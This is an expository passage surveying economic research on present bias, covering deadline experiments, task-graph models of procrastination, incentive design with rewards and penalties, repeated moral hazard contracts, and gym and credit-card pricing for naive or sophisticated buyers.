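The same two economists had earlier run an experiment in which deadlines seemed to do harm. Bisin and Hyndman (2019), in *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment*, had students at New York University alphabetize lists of words in their own time. One group of 81 had a week to complete a single list for $20, and another 197 had two weeks to complete three lists for $15 each. Late work earned nothing. Each list had 150 or 200 words and took most students less than an hour, but the software rejected any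 list with a mistake without showing where it was.

When students had one list and could set an earlier deadline, 31 percent did. With three lists, between 33 and 62 percent set one for the first list, depending on the session. Students were less likely to set an earlier deadline at the end of the semester, when they were presumably busier and had more reason to stay flexible.

Students with three lists completed 47.0 percent of them when they had no deadline before the end, 40.6 percent with evenly spaced deadlines, and 36.8 percent when they could choose their own. The difference between 47.0 and 36.8 percent is statistically significant. For students with a single list, the completion rate was 57.1 percent when they could set a deadline and 45.6 percent when they could not, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

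The records of failed attempts help explain why deadlines hurt. Students with deadlines often started shortly before they were due, which left little time to find mistakes. Those who started a few hours before a deadline had less than a 50 percent chance of finishing the list, while those who started a week or more ahead had at least a 70 percent chance. Failure also discouraged students from continuing, and 92 percent of those who gave up on the first list never tried the second. Students had not expected these problems; at the start, those with three lists put their chance of finishing all of them at between 83 and 90 percent.

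This overconfidence is about the difficulty of the task and their own persistence, and a person with β = 1 could have it too. In the 1999 model, the worker knows the distribution of costs and always succeeds once she decides to do the task. When people can fail, a deadline also takes away time for a second attempt.

Bisin and Hyndman also used survey answers to predict which students would set a deadline, and counted those students as present-biased. By this measure, present-biased students delayed a single list more than others did, but not a series of three. Bisin and Hyndman conclude that a series of tasks prompts people to control themselves. This may be true, but the measure can't establish it, because it probably misses fully naive students, who set no deadlines but are the most likely to procrastinate.

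Burger, Charness and Lynham (2010), in *Field and Online Experiments on Procrastination and Willpower*, offered 74 students in Santa Barbara $95 each to study in the library for 75 hours over five weeks. Some could spread the hours as they liked. The others had to reach 12 hours by the end of the first week, 24 by the end of the second and so on, or lose the whole payment. More than 60 percent of the first group finished, compared with about 40 percent of those with weekly minimums.

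### How far the experiments test the theory

The contracts in the last two experiments differ from the one that O'Donoghue and Rabin recommend. In their model, a worker who misses a deadline still has to do the task, and the larger penalties give her a stronger reason to do it soon. In the library experiment, a student who missed one weekly minimum could earn nothing more. In the word-list experiment, a late list was worth nothing, and the student could only move on to the next. Such deadlines unsurprisingly lower completion.

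The proofreading replication comes closer, because participants could still submit late work for a daily penalty. Its results count against the idea that evenly spaced deadlines reliably improve performance. But the theory doesn't predict that every deadline will help, because the right penalty depends on β and on the cost of the task. The experimenters did not set theirs to match either. Hyndman and Bisin also note that people finish tasks earlier with intermediate deadlines, even though they don't perform better overall. That might satisfy an employer who loses money on each day of delay.

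## Projects with many steps

In the models so far, a worker has a single task and decides only when to do it. In a longer project, she also decides how to do it, and she may give up partway through. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) describes such a project as a network (a directed graph). Each point is a state of progress, and each link is a step that takes the worker from one state to another at some cost. She has to get from the start to the goal, and no step leads back to an earlier state.

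At every point she compares all the routes to the goal, counting the next step in full and all later steps at β. If a step costs c and the cheapest way to finish after it costs d, the step feels like

c + βd.

The agent takes the step that minimizes her perceived cost of reaching the goal, then recalculates from her new position. If there is a reward r at the goal, she continues only while the perceived cost is at most βr. She discounts the reward even before the last step, because she gets it only after the work. The agent is fully naive unless stated otherwise, and δ is 1.

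### Giving up halfway and taking the long way round

In one of Kleinberg and Oren's examples, a project has two steps, requiring effort of 1 and then 4, and a reward of 7 at the end. To an agent with β = ½, the reward feels like 3.5. At the start, the work feels like 1 + ½ × 4 = 3, so she begins. After the first step, the remaining 4 counts in full and exceeds 3.5, so she gives up. She has lost 1, whereas finishing would have left her 2 better off under her long-run preferences. A sophisticated agent would foresee this and never start.

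She would finish the same project if its steps cost 2 and 3, because the work would feel like 3.5 at the start and 3 later. With two equal steps of 2.5, it would feel like 3.75 at the start and she wouldn't begin. Kleinberg and Oren work out the best division for a population in which β varies evenly between 0 and 1. If the total cost is c and the principal can divide it into k steps, the share of people who finish is at most

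(1 − c/r)^(1/k).

For a total cost of 5 and a reward of 7, this is 29 percent with one step, 53 percent with two and 66 percent with three. The best division into three steps has costs of about 1.04, 1.57 and 2.39. The costs increase because a person will accept a larger step when less work remains after it. With this division, everyone who starts the project finishes it, so nobody wastes effort.

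An agent who has to finish can still waste effort by changing routes. Suppose the route with the least total effort has steps of 16, 2 and 2, for a total of 20. Another route begins with a step of 8, after which she can finish with steps of 8 and 8 or with steps of 2 and 16. With β = 1/2, the three possibilities feel like 18, 16 and 17, so she takes the step of 8 and plans to continue with 8 and 8. After that step, the planned finish feels like 8 + 4 = 12 and the other feels like 2 + 8 = 10, so she switches to steps of 2 and 16. Her total effort is 26, the highest of the three.

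Repeated delay can do much more damage when each delay multiplies the cost. Suppose a job costs 1 today and its cost grows by half with each week of delay. To someone with β = 1/2, doing it next week always seems to cost 0.75 times as much as doing it now, so she waits. If she has to do it after ten weeks, it costs her 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. The ratio of actual to lowest cost grows exponentially with the number of weeks, whereas in the earlier example of a job costing 10, each day of delay added the same amount.

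### Which projects can go badly wrong

One step can raise the lowest cost of finishing by a factor of at most 1/β. The agent never takes a step whose perceived cost exceeds the full cost of the cheapest route from where she stands, so βd can't exceed that full cost, where d is the lowest cost of finishing after the step. A very large loss therefore requires many steps that raise the lowest cost of finishing, and at each of them she must be passing up a cheaper way to finish.

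Kleinberg and Oren use this to show that the ratio can grow exponentially with the size of the network only if the network contains a large "fan". A fan is a chain of states, each with its own exit towards the goal, like the weekly chances to do the job above. One may have to merge neighbouring states and ignore the direction of the steps to see it. In *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning*, Tang, Teng and colleagues (2014) found the exact limit when the largest fan has m exits: the agent's cost is at most (1/β)^(m−1) times the lowest cost. For five exits this is 16 when β is 1/2, but only about 2.4 when β is 0.8. A fan can cause a large loss only if the cost of the exits also rises along the chain.

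Some kinds of project limit how much extra effort present bias can cause. In *Present-biased optimization*, Fomin, Fraigniaud and Golovach (2022) consider tasks in which the agent has to assemble a collection of items, such as books that together cover a subject. Suppose one thick book takes 16 units of effort, while four thin ones take 5 each. With β = 2/3, the thin books feel like 5 + ⅔ × 15 = 15, so she starts on them. After two, the last two thin books feel like 5 + ⅔ × 5 ≈ 8.3, while the remaining half of the thick book takes 8, so she switches. Her total is 18. In tasks of this kind, the solution that takes the least effort stays available and never comes to require more, so no item she picks takes more effort than that whole solution. Her total effort is therefore at most the effort of that solution times the number of steps.

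Awareness of the bias also limits the loss. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) applies the network model to sophisticated agents. Such an agent's total cost never exceeds 1/β times the lowest possible cost, however long the project is. The same limit applies to the single job costing 10.

### Removing options

A principal can forbid certain steps in the project. In another of Kleinberg and Oren's examples, a student has three weeks to complete two small assignments. Her effort in a week is 1 if she does no assignments, 4 if she does one and 9 if she does both. Passing the course is worth 16, which feels like 8 because her β is 1/2.

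In the first week she does nothing, planning to do one assignment in each of the other two weeks. In the second week, keeping to this plan feels like a cost of 4 + 2 = 6, while leaving both assignments to the last week feels like 1 + 4.5 = 5.5, so she waits again. In the last week she faces a cost of 9 and drops out. If the teacher requires one assignment by the end of the second week, she does one that week and the other in the last week, and passes at a total cost of 9. The deadline works because she knows exactly how much effort each assignment takes, unlike the students in the word-list experiment.

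Removing every distraction can backfire, because the agent may need an option that she will never take. Suppose a training course costs 4 to enrol in and has a reward of 20, and β is again 1/2. After enrolling, she can take a demanding route that costs 11 in one step, or an easier-looking one that costs 5 and then 9. At the start, she plans to take the demanding route, so the project seems to cost 4 + 5.5 = 9.5. The reward seems worth 10, so she enrols. She then finds 11 too much, but the other route seems to cost 5 + 4.5 = 9.5, so she takes it and finishes. Without the demanding route, the project would have seemed to cost 4 + 7 = 11 at the start, and she would never have enrolled.

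The demanding route is a planned option, and the easier-looking one is the chosen option. In this case, she gains 2 from the mistake. Kleinberg and Oren compare her to someone who takes up the violin expecting to become a concert violinist and gets something worthwhile from playing at a lower level. They also point out that a designer could use the same structure to deceive people.

### Rewards along the way

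Instead of removing steps, a principal can place rewards at intermediate points. This can be exploitative if the agent never collects them. *Motivating Time-Inconsistent Agents* (Albers and Kraft, 2016) gives the example of a family that wants a girl with β = 1/3 to wash the car, which costs her 1. A reward for the washing alone would have to be at least 3. The family instead offers her 10 if she washes the car and then cleans her room, which costs 6. Before she starts, she values the net gain of 4 from the second job at 4/3, which is more than the cost of washing the car. Once the car is clean, she values the reward at about 3.3, less than the cost of cleaning the room, so she stops and the family pays her nothing.

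### Penalties

In *On the Value of Penalties in Time-Inconsistent Planning*, Albers and Kraft (2017) let the principal charge a fee for a step. A high enough fee works like a ban, so fees can do anything that removing options can. A small fee can also stop the agent from taking an exit today while leaving that exit in her plans for tomorrow, which a ban can't do.

Charging fees can reduce the necessary reward by a factor of up to 1/β compared with removing options. For example, an agent with β = 1/2 might be on a long road of tiny steps, which she can leave at any point by an exit that costs 2, payable one step after she enters it. She needs a reward of at least 4 to complete the exit, and banning exits doesn't lower this. Suppose each step on the road costs 0.005 and the principal charges 0.1 for entering an exit. Leaving now then feels like 0.1 + ½ × 2 = 1.1, while taking one more step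 and then leaving feels like 0.005 + ½ × 2.1 = 1.055. She therefore always takes one more step and reaches the goal along the road without ever paying the fee, so a reward of 2.2 is enough.

This saving leaves the agent worse off. The road in the example has 1,600 steps, so she does 8 units of work in total for a reward of 2.2. With a reward of 4 and no fees, she would have done 2 units of work. Albers and Kraft assume that the principal makes no money from the fees, but they judge a design by how small a reward it needs, so a design can do very well by their measure even if it is bad for the agent by her own long-run preferences.

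### How hard it is to find a good design

Checking whether a design works only requires following the agent from one state to the next, but finding the best design is much harder. Tang and colleagues, and Albers and Kraft, proved that choosing which steps to remove, or where to place rewards, is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case of such a problem without its running time growing extremely fast as the network gets larger, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

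A fast algorithm may still come close to the smallest reward that works. The table shows what Albers and Kraft proved about how close it can get for a network with n states. The limits in the last column hold unless all NP-hard problems of this kind can be solved quickly.

| Tool | A fast algorithm gets within a factor of | No fast algorithm can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Removing options | 1 + √n | less than √n/3 |
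| Penalties | 2 | 1.08192 or less |
| Intermediate rewards | none | any factor |

With 100 states, the guarantee for removing options is a factor of 11, while for penalties it remains 2. No guarantee is possible for intermediate rewards because it is already hard to tell whether the principal can get the project done without paying anything, as the family did with the car.

These results concern the worst cases in large networks, and a small project can still be planned. If a project has 15 steps that the principal could remove, there are 32,768 possible designs, and a computer can check them all almost instantly. With 60 such steps, there are more than 10¹⁸ designs. Penalties are easier still, because the principal only has to search the possible routes. For each route, Albers and Kraft give a quick procedure that works backwards from the goal and sets every fee just high enough to make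 leaving the route look worse than staying on it.

The principal often cares how the agent finishes as well as whether she does. In *Principal-Agent Problems with Present-Biased Agents* (Oren and Soker, 2019), the reward is fixed and each step has a value to the principal, who removes options so that the agent finishes by the most valuable route possible. Oren and Soker give algorithms for some cases and impossibility results for others. In *How to guide a present-biased agent through prescribed tasks?* (Belova, Dementiev and colleagues, 2024), the principal instead needs the agent to complete certain critical steps. Finding the right steps to remove is then NP-hard even if no route has more than eight steps, because a project can have a great many short routes.

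Belova, Dementiev and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent*, also let the principal add steps, and look for the smallest number of changes. In their example, a team leader wants an engineer with β = 1/2 to evaluate a system properly before delivering it. The reward of 36 feels like 18 to him. The thorough route, which includes the evaluation, has three steps that each take 10 units of effort. After its first step, he can take a shortcut with steps of 2 and 10. A separate simplified route has steps of 10, 8 and 8. At the start, the thorough route feels like 20, the shortcut like 16 (including the first step) and the simplified route like 18, so he plans on the shortcut. If the leader only removes the shortcut, he takes the simplified route, so she also adds a step of 1 from the end of that route's first step to the evaluation. After that first step,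 continuing feels like 8 + 4 = 12 and switching feels like 1 + 10 = 11, so he switches and does the evaluation.

Belova and colleagues show that the best changes are quick to find when the network is close to a tree and the total effort of a route can take only a few values, as it might if a manager estimates effort in whole days. If it can take many values, the problem is NP-hard even for networks that are nearly trees. They argue that real projects tend to be simple because people organise work in stages and hierarchies, with a few points where all the work comes together. This seems plausible, though they do not test it on actual projects.

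### When the principal does not know β

For a small project, a more serious difficulty is that the best design depends on β. *The Price of Uncertainty in Present-Biased Planning* (Albers and Kraft, 2017) gives an example with two runners who have two weeks to train for a race. Light training takes 1 unit of effort each week. Hard training takes 3 units in the first week and 9 in the second. The race then takes 13 units after two light weeks, 1 after two hard weeks and 16 after one of each. Finishing is worth 27 units.

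Suppose Alice's β is 0.49 and Bob's is 0.51. At the start, Alice perceives the total effort as 7.86 with two light weeks of training and 7.90 with two hard weeks, so she trains lightly and finishes the race. Bob perceives it as 8.14 and 8.10, so he slightly prefers two hard weeks and starts training hard. But in the second week, hard training feels like 9.51 to him and light training like 9.16, so he switches. The race then takes 16 units of effort for a reward that feels like 13.77, so he drops out, even though he is less biased than Alice. A fee of 0.5 for switching would keep him training hard until the end and would not affect her.

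One set of fees can often serve many people. Albers and Kraft prove that if β is fixed but unknown, the principal needs at most twice the reward needed for whichever single value of β requires the most. The principal doesn't have to check every possible β either, because agents with different β take at most as many different routes as there are links in the network.

Allowing for a β that changes during the project can raise the necessary reward by a factor of up to 1 plus the ratio of the highest β to the lowest, which is 2.8 if β can move between 0.5 and 0.9. In *Procrastination with Variable Present Bias*, Gravin, Immorlica and colleagues (2016) study agents whose β varies at random from step to step. Depending on how β varies, the worst ratio of actual to lowest cost either grows exponentially with time or stays below a constant. They also find better limits for projects in which the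 cost of finishing never rises as the agent goes along.

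## Pay over time when effort is hidden

In the previous section, the employer could see each step the worker took. Many employers see only results, which depend on luck as well as effort. Paying for results makes the worker's income risky, and a risk-averse worker wants extra pay for bearing that risk. When the job lasts several periods, the employer can reduce this cost by spreading each reward over time, but this works less well when the worker has present bias.

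### Spreading a reward over two periods

The standard model is William Rogerson's *Repeated Moral Hazard* (1985), in which the worker has no present bias. Suppose, for example, that a wage of w dollars gives a worker √w units of utility and she spends each wage in the period she gets it. Her project succeeds half the time if she works and a quarter of the time if she shirks. Working lowers her utility by 5 units per period, and another job would give her 25 units per period, net of the disutility of effort. Neither side discounts the future (δ = 1).

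If the employer could see her effort, a fixed wage of $900 would be enough. That wage is worth 30 units to her, and effort takes away 5, leaving the 25 she needs. When effort is hidden, the employer has to pay her more for success than for failure. Working raises her chance of success by 25 percentage points, so success must be worth at least 5 ÷ ¼ = 20 units more to her than failure. For a single period, the cheapest contract gives her 40 units ($1,600) for success and 20 ($400) for failure. The average wage is $1,000, which is $100 more than the fixed wage because the employer has to compensate her for the risk.

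This contract would cost $2,000 over two periods. The employer can reduce that by paying half of the first period's reward in the second period. If the worker succeeds in the first period, she gets 35 units at once and an average of 35 in the second period. If she fails, she gets 25 at once and an average of 25 in the second. This splits the first period's gap of 20 into two gaps of 10. The cost of risk rises with the square of the gap, so the two smaller gaps cost $25 each, compared with $100 for the original, and the total falls to $1,950. The second-period amounts are averages because her pay in that period must also differ by 20 between success and failure in that period.

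Giving the worker one more unit of utility costs 1/u′(w) dollars, where u′(w) is the utility she gets from an extra dollar. Rogerson's general rule is that under the best contract, this cost today equals its average tomorrow, whatever today's result. In the example the cost is 2√w. After a success it is 70 today and either 90 or 50 tomorrow, which averages 70.

### What changes with present bias

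In *Repeated Moral Hazard with a Time-Inconsistent Agent*, Yılmaz (2013) models a sophisticated worker with β-δ preferences. She signs the contract at date 0 and works at dates 1 and 2, like someone who accepts a job in March and starts in September. She is not paid at date 0, and both sides must keep to the contract.

Let p be the chance of success if she works, q the chance if she shirks, and ψ the cost of effort. Her date-1 wage gives her utility u_h after a success and u_l after a failure. V_h and V_l are the utility she can then expect at date 2, after the cost of effort. If refusing the contract is worth z to her, the participation constraint is

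p(u_h + δV_h) + (1 − p)(u_l + δV_l) − ψ ≥ z.

When she signs, both working dates lie in the future, so β cancels. The incentive constraint at date 1 is

u_h − u_l + βδ(V_h − V_l) ≥ ψ/(p − q).

Part of the reward now arrives at once and part later, so β applies to the second part. At date 2, all of the remaining pay is immediate. If u_ih and u_il are her utilities from pay after success and failure at date 2, given result i at date 1, the constraint is

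u_ih − u_il ≥ ψ/(p − q).

Present bias therefore enters the problem only through the date-1 incentive constraint.

The employer looks for the cheapest contract that meets all three constraints. Let h(u) be the wage that gives utility u, and C(V) the lowest expected wage at date 2 that gives her V and keeps her working. If the employer also discounts by δ, the expected cost is

p h(u_h) + (1 − p)h(u_l) + δ[p C(V_h) + (1 − p)C(V_l)].

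Let λ and μ be the multipliers on the participation constraint and the date-1 incentive constraint, which measure how much tightening each one adds to the cost. Setting the derivatives to zero gives four conditions:

h′(u_h) = λ + μ/p

h′(u_l) = λ − μ/(1 − p)

C′(V_h) = λ + βμ/p

C′(V_l) = λ − βμ/(1 − p).

Subtracting the third from the first, and the fourth from the second, gives

h′(u_h) − C′(V_h) = (1 − β)μ/p

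h′(u_l) − C′(V_l) = −(1 − β)μ/(1 − p).

When β = 1, both differences are zero, which is Rogerson's rule. When β is below 1, an extra unit of utility after a success costs more at date 1 than at date 2, and after a failure it costs less. The employer could save money by moving some of the bonus and some of the penalty to date 2, but then the worker would shirk at date 1. At date 1, the reward for success and the punishment for failure are both larger than in the contract for a time-consistent worker.

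In the example, a worker with β = 1/2 gets 38 units after a success at date 1 and 22 after a failure. At date 2 she gets 34 on average if she succeeded at date 1 and 26 if she failed. The incentive at date 1 is therefore 16 + ½ × 8 = 20, which is just enough to make her work. If the employer gave her the time-consistent worker's contract, the incentive would be 10 + ½ × 10 = 15, and she would shirk.

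| | β = 1 | β = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Date-1 wage after success | $1,225 | $1,444 |
| Date-1 wage after failure | $625 | $484 |
| Average date-2 wage after date-1 success | $1,325 | $1,256 |
| Average date-2 wage after date-1 failure | $725 | $776 |
| Average total cost | $1,950 | $1,980 |

The total cost in the example is 1,900 + 100/(1 + β²) dollars for any β. With β = 0.8, it is about $1,961, only $11 more than for a time-consistent worker.

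Balletta and Immordino (2013), in *On Repeated Moral Hazard with a Present Biased Agent*, study the same problem with any number of possible results. Their version of Rogerson's rule is

β × (cost today) + (1 − β) × (average cost today over all results) = average cost tomorrow,

where "cost" again means the cost of one more unit of utility. A lower β makes future pay respond less to today's result. In the example the cost is proportional to utility, so after a success the rule gives ½ × 38 + ½ × 30 = 34.

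The same shift towards early rewards appears in Yılmaz's extensions. When effort can vary continuously, a good result is one that extra effort makes more likely. When the worker also works on the day she signs, β enters the participation constraint, but rewards and penalties still shift towards the earlier of the two remaining dates.

### Which worker is cheaper to employ

Yılmaz proves that a sophisticated worker is less profitable than a time-consistent worker with the same δ. He also compares her with a worker who discounts by βδ between any two periods, and so is impatient but never changes her mind. He finds that this impatient worker is less profitable than the sophisticated one if the impatient worker's contract gives her more expected utility at date 2 than her alternative would, which he calls a mild condition.

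The condition is restrictive. A consistently impatient worker will give up a lot of later pay for a little more now, so a patient employer pays her early. In the example, a worker who always counts next period at half gets an average of $1,360 at date 1 and $440 at date 2, and the $1,800 total is less than the employer pays either of the other workers. Her expected utility at date 2 is below her alternative, so the condition fails. With square-root utility and an employer who discounts by δ, the condition always fails. The employer can't save money this way on the sophisticated worker, because when she signs, she gives the two working dates the same relative weight as the employer does.

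### Saving, borrowing and quitting

These contracts all assume that the worker spends each wage when she gets it. Rogerson showed that a time-consistent worker would rather save some of her date-1 wage. Abraham, Koehne and Pavoni (2011) point out that if she can save secretly, she will depart from the contract by saving and possibly by working less. A later failure would hurt her less if she had savings, so she would have less reason to avoid one.

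Balletta and Immordino show that a worker with a strong enough present bias would rather borrow than save. In the example, at an interest rate of zero, a worker with β = 0.95 wants to save after either result, while one with β = 0.8 wants to borrow. They suggest that borrowing may be less of a problem for the employer than saving, because lenders may refuse the worker credit, whereas it is hard to stop anyone from saving.

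Moving a bonus from next month to this month would hardly strengthen the incentive for a worker with savings, because she cares little which day she is paid. The model fits best when a worker spends her pay as she gets it, or when the reward is something she consumes immediately.

Yılmaz also lets the worker quit after date 1. His condition for keeping her is that her expected utility at date 2, averaged over success and failure at date 1, is at least as high as her alternative. In the example the two are equal. But a worker who has just failed can expect only 26 − 5 = 21 at date 2, so she would leave for the job worth 25. To keep her, the employer must raise the utility she expects from date-2 pay after a failure from 26 to 30. The cheapest contract then gives her about 19 units of utility from pay for a failure at date 1, instead of 22, and the total cost rises to about $1,992.

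### When the worker is naive

In a companion paper, Yılmaz finds that the employer chooses not to deceive a naive worker and earns the same profit from her as from a sophisticated one. In the example, a fully naive worker who signs the sophisticated worker's contract expects that at date 1 she will value success 16 + 8 = 24 units more than failure. She will actually value it only 20 units more, but either difference is enough to make her work, so she predicts her effort correctly.

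This result depends on effort having only two levels. If effort can vary more finely, Balletta and Immordino show that a naive worker expects to work harder than she will, and so overestimates her chance of a reward. She accepts any contract that a sophisticated worker would accept, and some that a sophisticated worker would refuse. An employer who badly needs the job done, and doesn't know which kind of worker is applying, therefore offers the contract designed for the sophisticated worker. The employer can profit further from naivety by offering a menu with an option that the worker plans to take but never does.

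### When results reveal effort

Yılmaz's result requires luck, as well as effort, to affect the outcome. Scott Gilpatric's *Present-Biased Preferences, Self-Awareness and Shirking* (2008) also studies contracts for present-biased workers, but, as Yılmaz explains, profit in that model depends only on effort, so the employer can infer how hard the worker tried.

Suppose the project in the example succeeded if and only if the worker made an effort. The employer could then pay her $900 for success and nothing for failure. The worker would always make an effort and bear no risk, and the total would be $1,800 for every value of β above. If she were paid long after the work, present bias would weaken her incentive, but a larger reward would correct this without exposing her to risk.

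Limits on penalties also change the result. Balletta and Immordino consider a risk-neutral worker whose wage can't fall below zero. She can shirk at no cost, so if her alternative is worth zero, any contract that makes her work is worth accepting. The employer then only has to satisfy the incentive constraints, and treats her exactly like a time-consistent worker with discount factor βδ.

### Effort at every moment

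In a continuous-time model, the worker can adjust her effort at every moment, and output rises with effort but also fluctuates at random. *A Continuous-Time Version of the Principal–Agent Problem* (Sannikov, 2008) is the benchmark for a time-consistent worker. In that model, the employer only has to track the worker's continuation value, the utility she expects from the rest of the contract.

Without exponential discounting, this value depends on which of the worker's selves calculates it. On Monday, she weighs Wednesday's effort against Friday's pay differently than she does on Tuesday. Her problem therefore becomes a game among her selves, as in the β-δ model, but with a new player at every moment. The solution is an equilibrium, a plan from which no self can gain by deviating briefly.

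In *Renegotiation and Dynamic Inconsistency*, Cetemen, Feng and Urgun (2022) find that this game complicates the employer's task less than one might expect. Effort has no lasting effect in their model, so the employer only needs to give the current self a reason to work. As in Sannikov's model, an extra unit of output must raise her valuation of the contract by enough to compensate her for the extra effort.

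The principal's own inconsistency matters much more, because she may later want to change the terms, and the contracts allow renegotiation. Cetemen and colleagues have in mind a company board that employs a chief executive. A board that decides unanimously can show present bias as a group even if every member discounts exponentially. When a principal with quasi-hyperbolic discounting has a fixed end date, the strength of incentives changes direction near the end, whereas with a time-consistent principal it moves in one direction throughout. Cetemen and colleagues suggest that this could help explain how executives' incentives change as they approach retirement.

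### Why total output is no longer enough

In a 1987 model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, the best contract is linear. It pays the agent a fixed sum plus a constant share of total output, regardless of when the output is produced. Hernández and Possamaï (2023) show in *Time-inconsistent contract theory* that the timing generally matters when the agent is time-inconsistent.

Their simplest case has a risk-neutral employer and a risk-neutral, sophisticated worker. Effort a costs her a²/2 at each moment, and she gets a single payment at time T. With D(t) as her discount function, the payment for each unit of output produced at time t works out as

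D(T) / (D(t) × D(T − t)).

The rate measures how much the agent's discounting changes between signing the contract and working at time t. At signing, she gives payday a weight of D(T)/D(t) relative to time t, but when time t arrives she gives it a weight of D(T − t). Under exponential discounting the two weights are equal, so the rate is always 1 and the contract is linear.

Under β-δ discounting, the rate is 1/β at every time between the start and payday, the same correction as in the first section's example. The contract is still almost linear. With the hyperbola D(t) = 1/(1 + t) and T = 3, the rate rises from 1 at the start to about 1.56 halfway through and returns to 1 at the end, so output halfway through earns about 56% more than output at either end.

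Hernández and Possamaï also find that stronger hyperbolic discounting makes the worker put in more effort early on, which they take as a sign that sophistication can help overcome procrastination. A simpler explanation is that the rate of pay fully corrects for each working self's preferences, so effort at time t equals D(T)/D(t), which depends only on the preferences of the self who signs the contract. She agrees to that timing in advance, and the employer would choose the same timing if effort were visible.

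They also study two versions of Holmström and Milgrom's model with a risk-averse worker. If she discounts the utility of her final net income, the best contract is still linear. If she discounts the income itself and then applies her utility function, the best contract is linear only when there is no discounting, though they solve this version only within a restricted class of contracts. Even exponential discounting makes her time-inconsistent in this second version, because the discounted value of the payment grows as payday approaches and she becomes less willing to take risks with it. Linear contracts can therefore stop being optimal even without present bias.

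They conjectured that the best incentives in this version could be fixed in advance, regardless of output. Possamaï and Talbi (2025) argue in *Optimal control of Volterra integral diffusions and application to contract theory* that this is false unless the employer has almost no freedom in choosing the contract, a possibility they could not rule out. They describe part of their reasoning as heuristic.

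The same paper makes some of these problems easier to solve. In general, the employer has to keep track of how every self values the contract, and these values must all be consistent with the same final payment. If the discount function is a sum of a few exponential functions, the employer only has to track a few numbers. For a smooth version of β-δ discounting, which is a sum of two exponentials, two numbers are enough.

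Rivera (2023), in *Contracting with a Present-Biased Agent*, models a naive worker in continuous time. The worker is risk-neutral and her pay can't be negative. Her effort is proportional to βφ, where φ measures how strongly her expected future pay responds to output, but she expects it to be proportional to β̂φ. With β = 0.8 and β̂ = 1, she expects to work 25 percent harder than she does. She therefore overestimates her chance of earning rewards for very high performance, so the employer can attract her with rewards she is unlikely to get. The more naive she is, the later the best contract pays her and the more strongly her pay responds to results.

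Rivera also finds that the employer may pay a signing bonus, which Yılmaz rules out by assuming that no money changes hands at date 0. A present-biased worker gives a bonus its full weight when she signs but discounts all later pay by β. This reasoning again assumes she spends the money when she gets it.

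## Fees, usage prices and automatic renewal

When the principal is a seller, the agent pays for the contract, and her later selves decide how much to use it. In *Contract Design and Self-Control* (2004), Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier worked out what such a seller should charge. The firm in their model offers a two-part tariff, with a flat fee L plus a price p for each use. They find that the firm sets p below marginal cost for an investment good, such as a gym, and above marginal cost for a leisure good.

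### The best price for a visit

A buyer signs before she knows how much effort a visit to the gym will take. In the next period she pays L, learns her effort cost c, and decides whether to go. If she goes, she pays p at once and gets a benefit b one period later, and the visit costs the firm a. She goes when

c ≤ βδb − p.

When she signs, all of this lies in the future, so β cancels, as it did for the worker signing an employment contract. But she expects to go whenever c ≤ β̂δb − p, and she values each of those visits at δb − p − c. If her alternative is worth nothing, a monopolist can charge a flat fee equal to the total value she expects, on average, from her visits.

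Let q be the probability that she goes and q̂ the probability that she expects to go. Let f and f̂ be the densities of c at the two cutoffs, which measure how many actual and expected visits a small price cut adds. The most profitable price is

p = a − (1 − β̂)δb × f̂/f − (q̂ − q)/f.

To see why, suppose the firm cuts p slightly. The buyer expects to save money on q̂ visits, so the firm can raise the fee by that much, but it gives up revenue on only q visits. She also expects to make a few extra visits. Each is worth (1 − β̂)δb to her under her long-run preferences, so she will accept a higher fee for them. But the firm loses a − p on every extra visit she actually makes. At the best price, the two gains equal this loss.

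The first deduction in the formula is for commitment. A buyer who knows that she will skip visits worth making will pay a higher fee for a contract that makes the visits cheap. The second deduction is for overestimated self-control, and it is zero for a sophisticated buyer because her q̂ = q. For a fully naive buyer, β̂ = 1, so the first deduction is zero and the whole discount comes from the second.

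Suppose that b = 10, δ = 1, β = 0.7 and a = 4, and that c is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 12. A visit is worth making when c is below 10 − 4 = 6, which is half the time. If the firm charged 4, the buyer would go only when c is below 0.7 × 10 − 4 = 3. The best price is 1, which raises the cutoff to 7 − 1 = 6.

| | Price | Fee | Expects to go | Goes | Buyer's net gain | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
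| Time-consistent | 4 | 1.5 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1.5 |
| Sophisticated, β = 0.7 | 1 | 3 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1.5 |
| Partly naive, β̂ = 0.8 | 1 | 3.21 | 58% | 50% | −0.21 | 1.71 |
| Fully naive | 1 | 3.375 | 75% | 50% | −0.375 | 1.875 |

The discount of 3 is due entirely to commitment for the sophisticated buyer, entirely to overestimation for the fully naive buyer, and 2 to commitment and 1 to overestimation for the partly naive buyer. All three behave the same way once they have signed. The naive buyers lose only because they pay in advance for visits they will not make.

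In the model, the price of a visit is an immediate cost. If the price is instead added to a bill and reduces later consumption, the buyer discounts it by β, as she does the benefit. The best price for the sophisticated buyer in the example is then about 1.43, still well below cost.

### When effort costs are not uniform

A sophisticated buyer always gets the efficient price, a − (1 − β)δb, because the firm can charge her for every improvement in her behaviour. A naive buyer gets the same price in the example only because costs are uniformly distributed. The firm profits from the visits she wrongly expects to make, and their number depends on how often the cost c falls between her actual cutoff and her expected one.

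Suppose instead that high costs are more common than low ones, with a density of c/72 between 0 and 12. The buyer is now more likely to face a cost at which she expects to go but won't, so the firm can charge a much higher fee by lowering the price per visit. It cuts the price to about 0.33, and a fully naive buyer goes whenever c is below 6.67, which is too often. If low costs are more common, with a density of (12 − c)/72, the firm gains less from her mistake. It charges 1.67 per visit, and she goes too seldom. Naivety can therefore waste effort as well as transfer money to the firm.

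### Pleasures priced above cost

For a leisure good, the two deductions become additions. Suppose the good gives a pleasure worth v now, causes a harm of 5 later and costs the firm 1 to supply. With β = 0.7, the buyer counts the harm as 3.5 when she decides. She should indulge only when v is above 6, and at a price of 2.5 that is what she does.

The sophisticated buyer welcomes this price because it restrains her. A fully naive buyer expects to count the harm in full and to indulge only when v is above 7.5. If v is uniform between 0 and 12, she expects to pay the price 37.5 percent of the time but pays it half the time. The firm profits from charging for uses she doesn't anticipate, so it keeps the price of use high and the entry fee low. A credit card with no annual fee and a high interest rate is priced this way.

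### What competition changes

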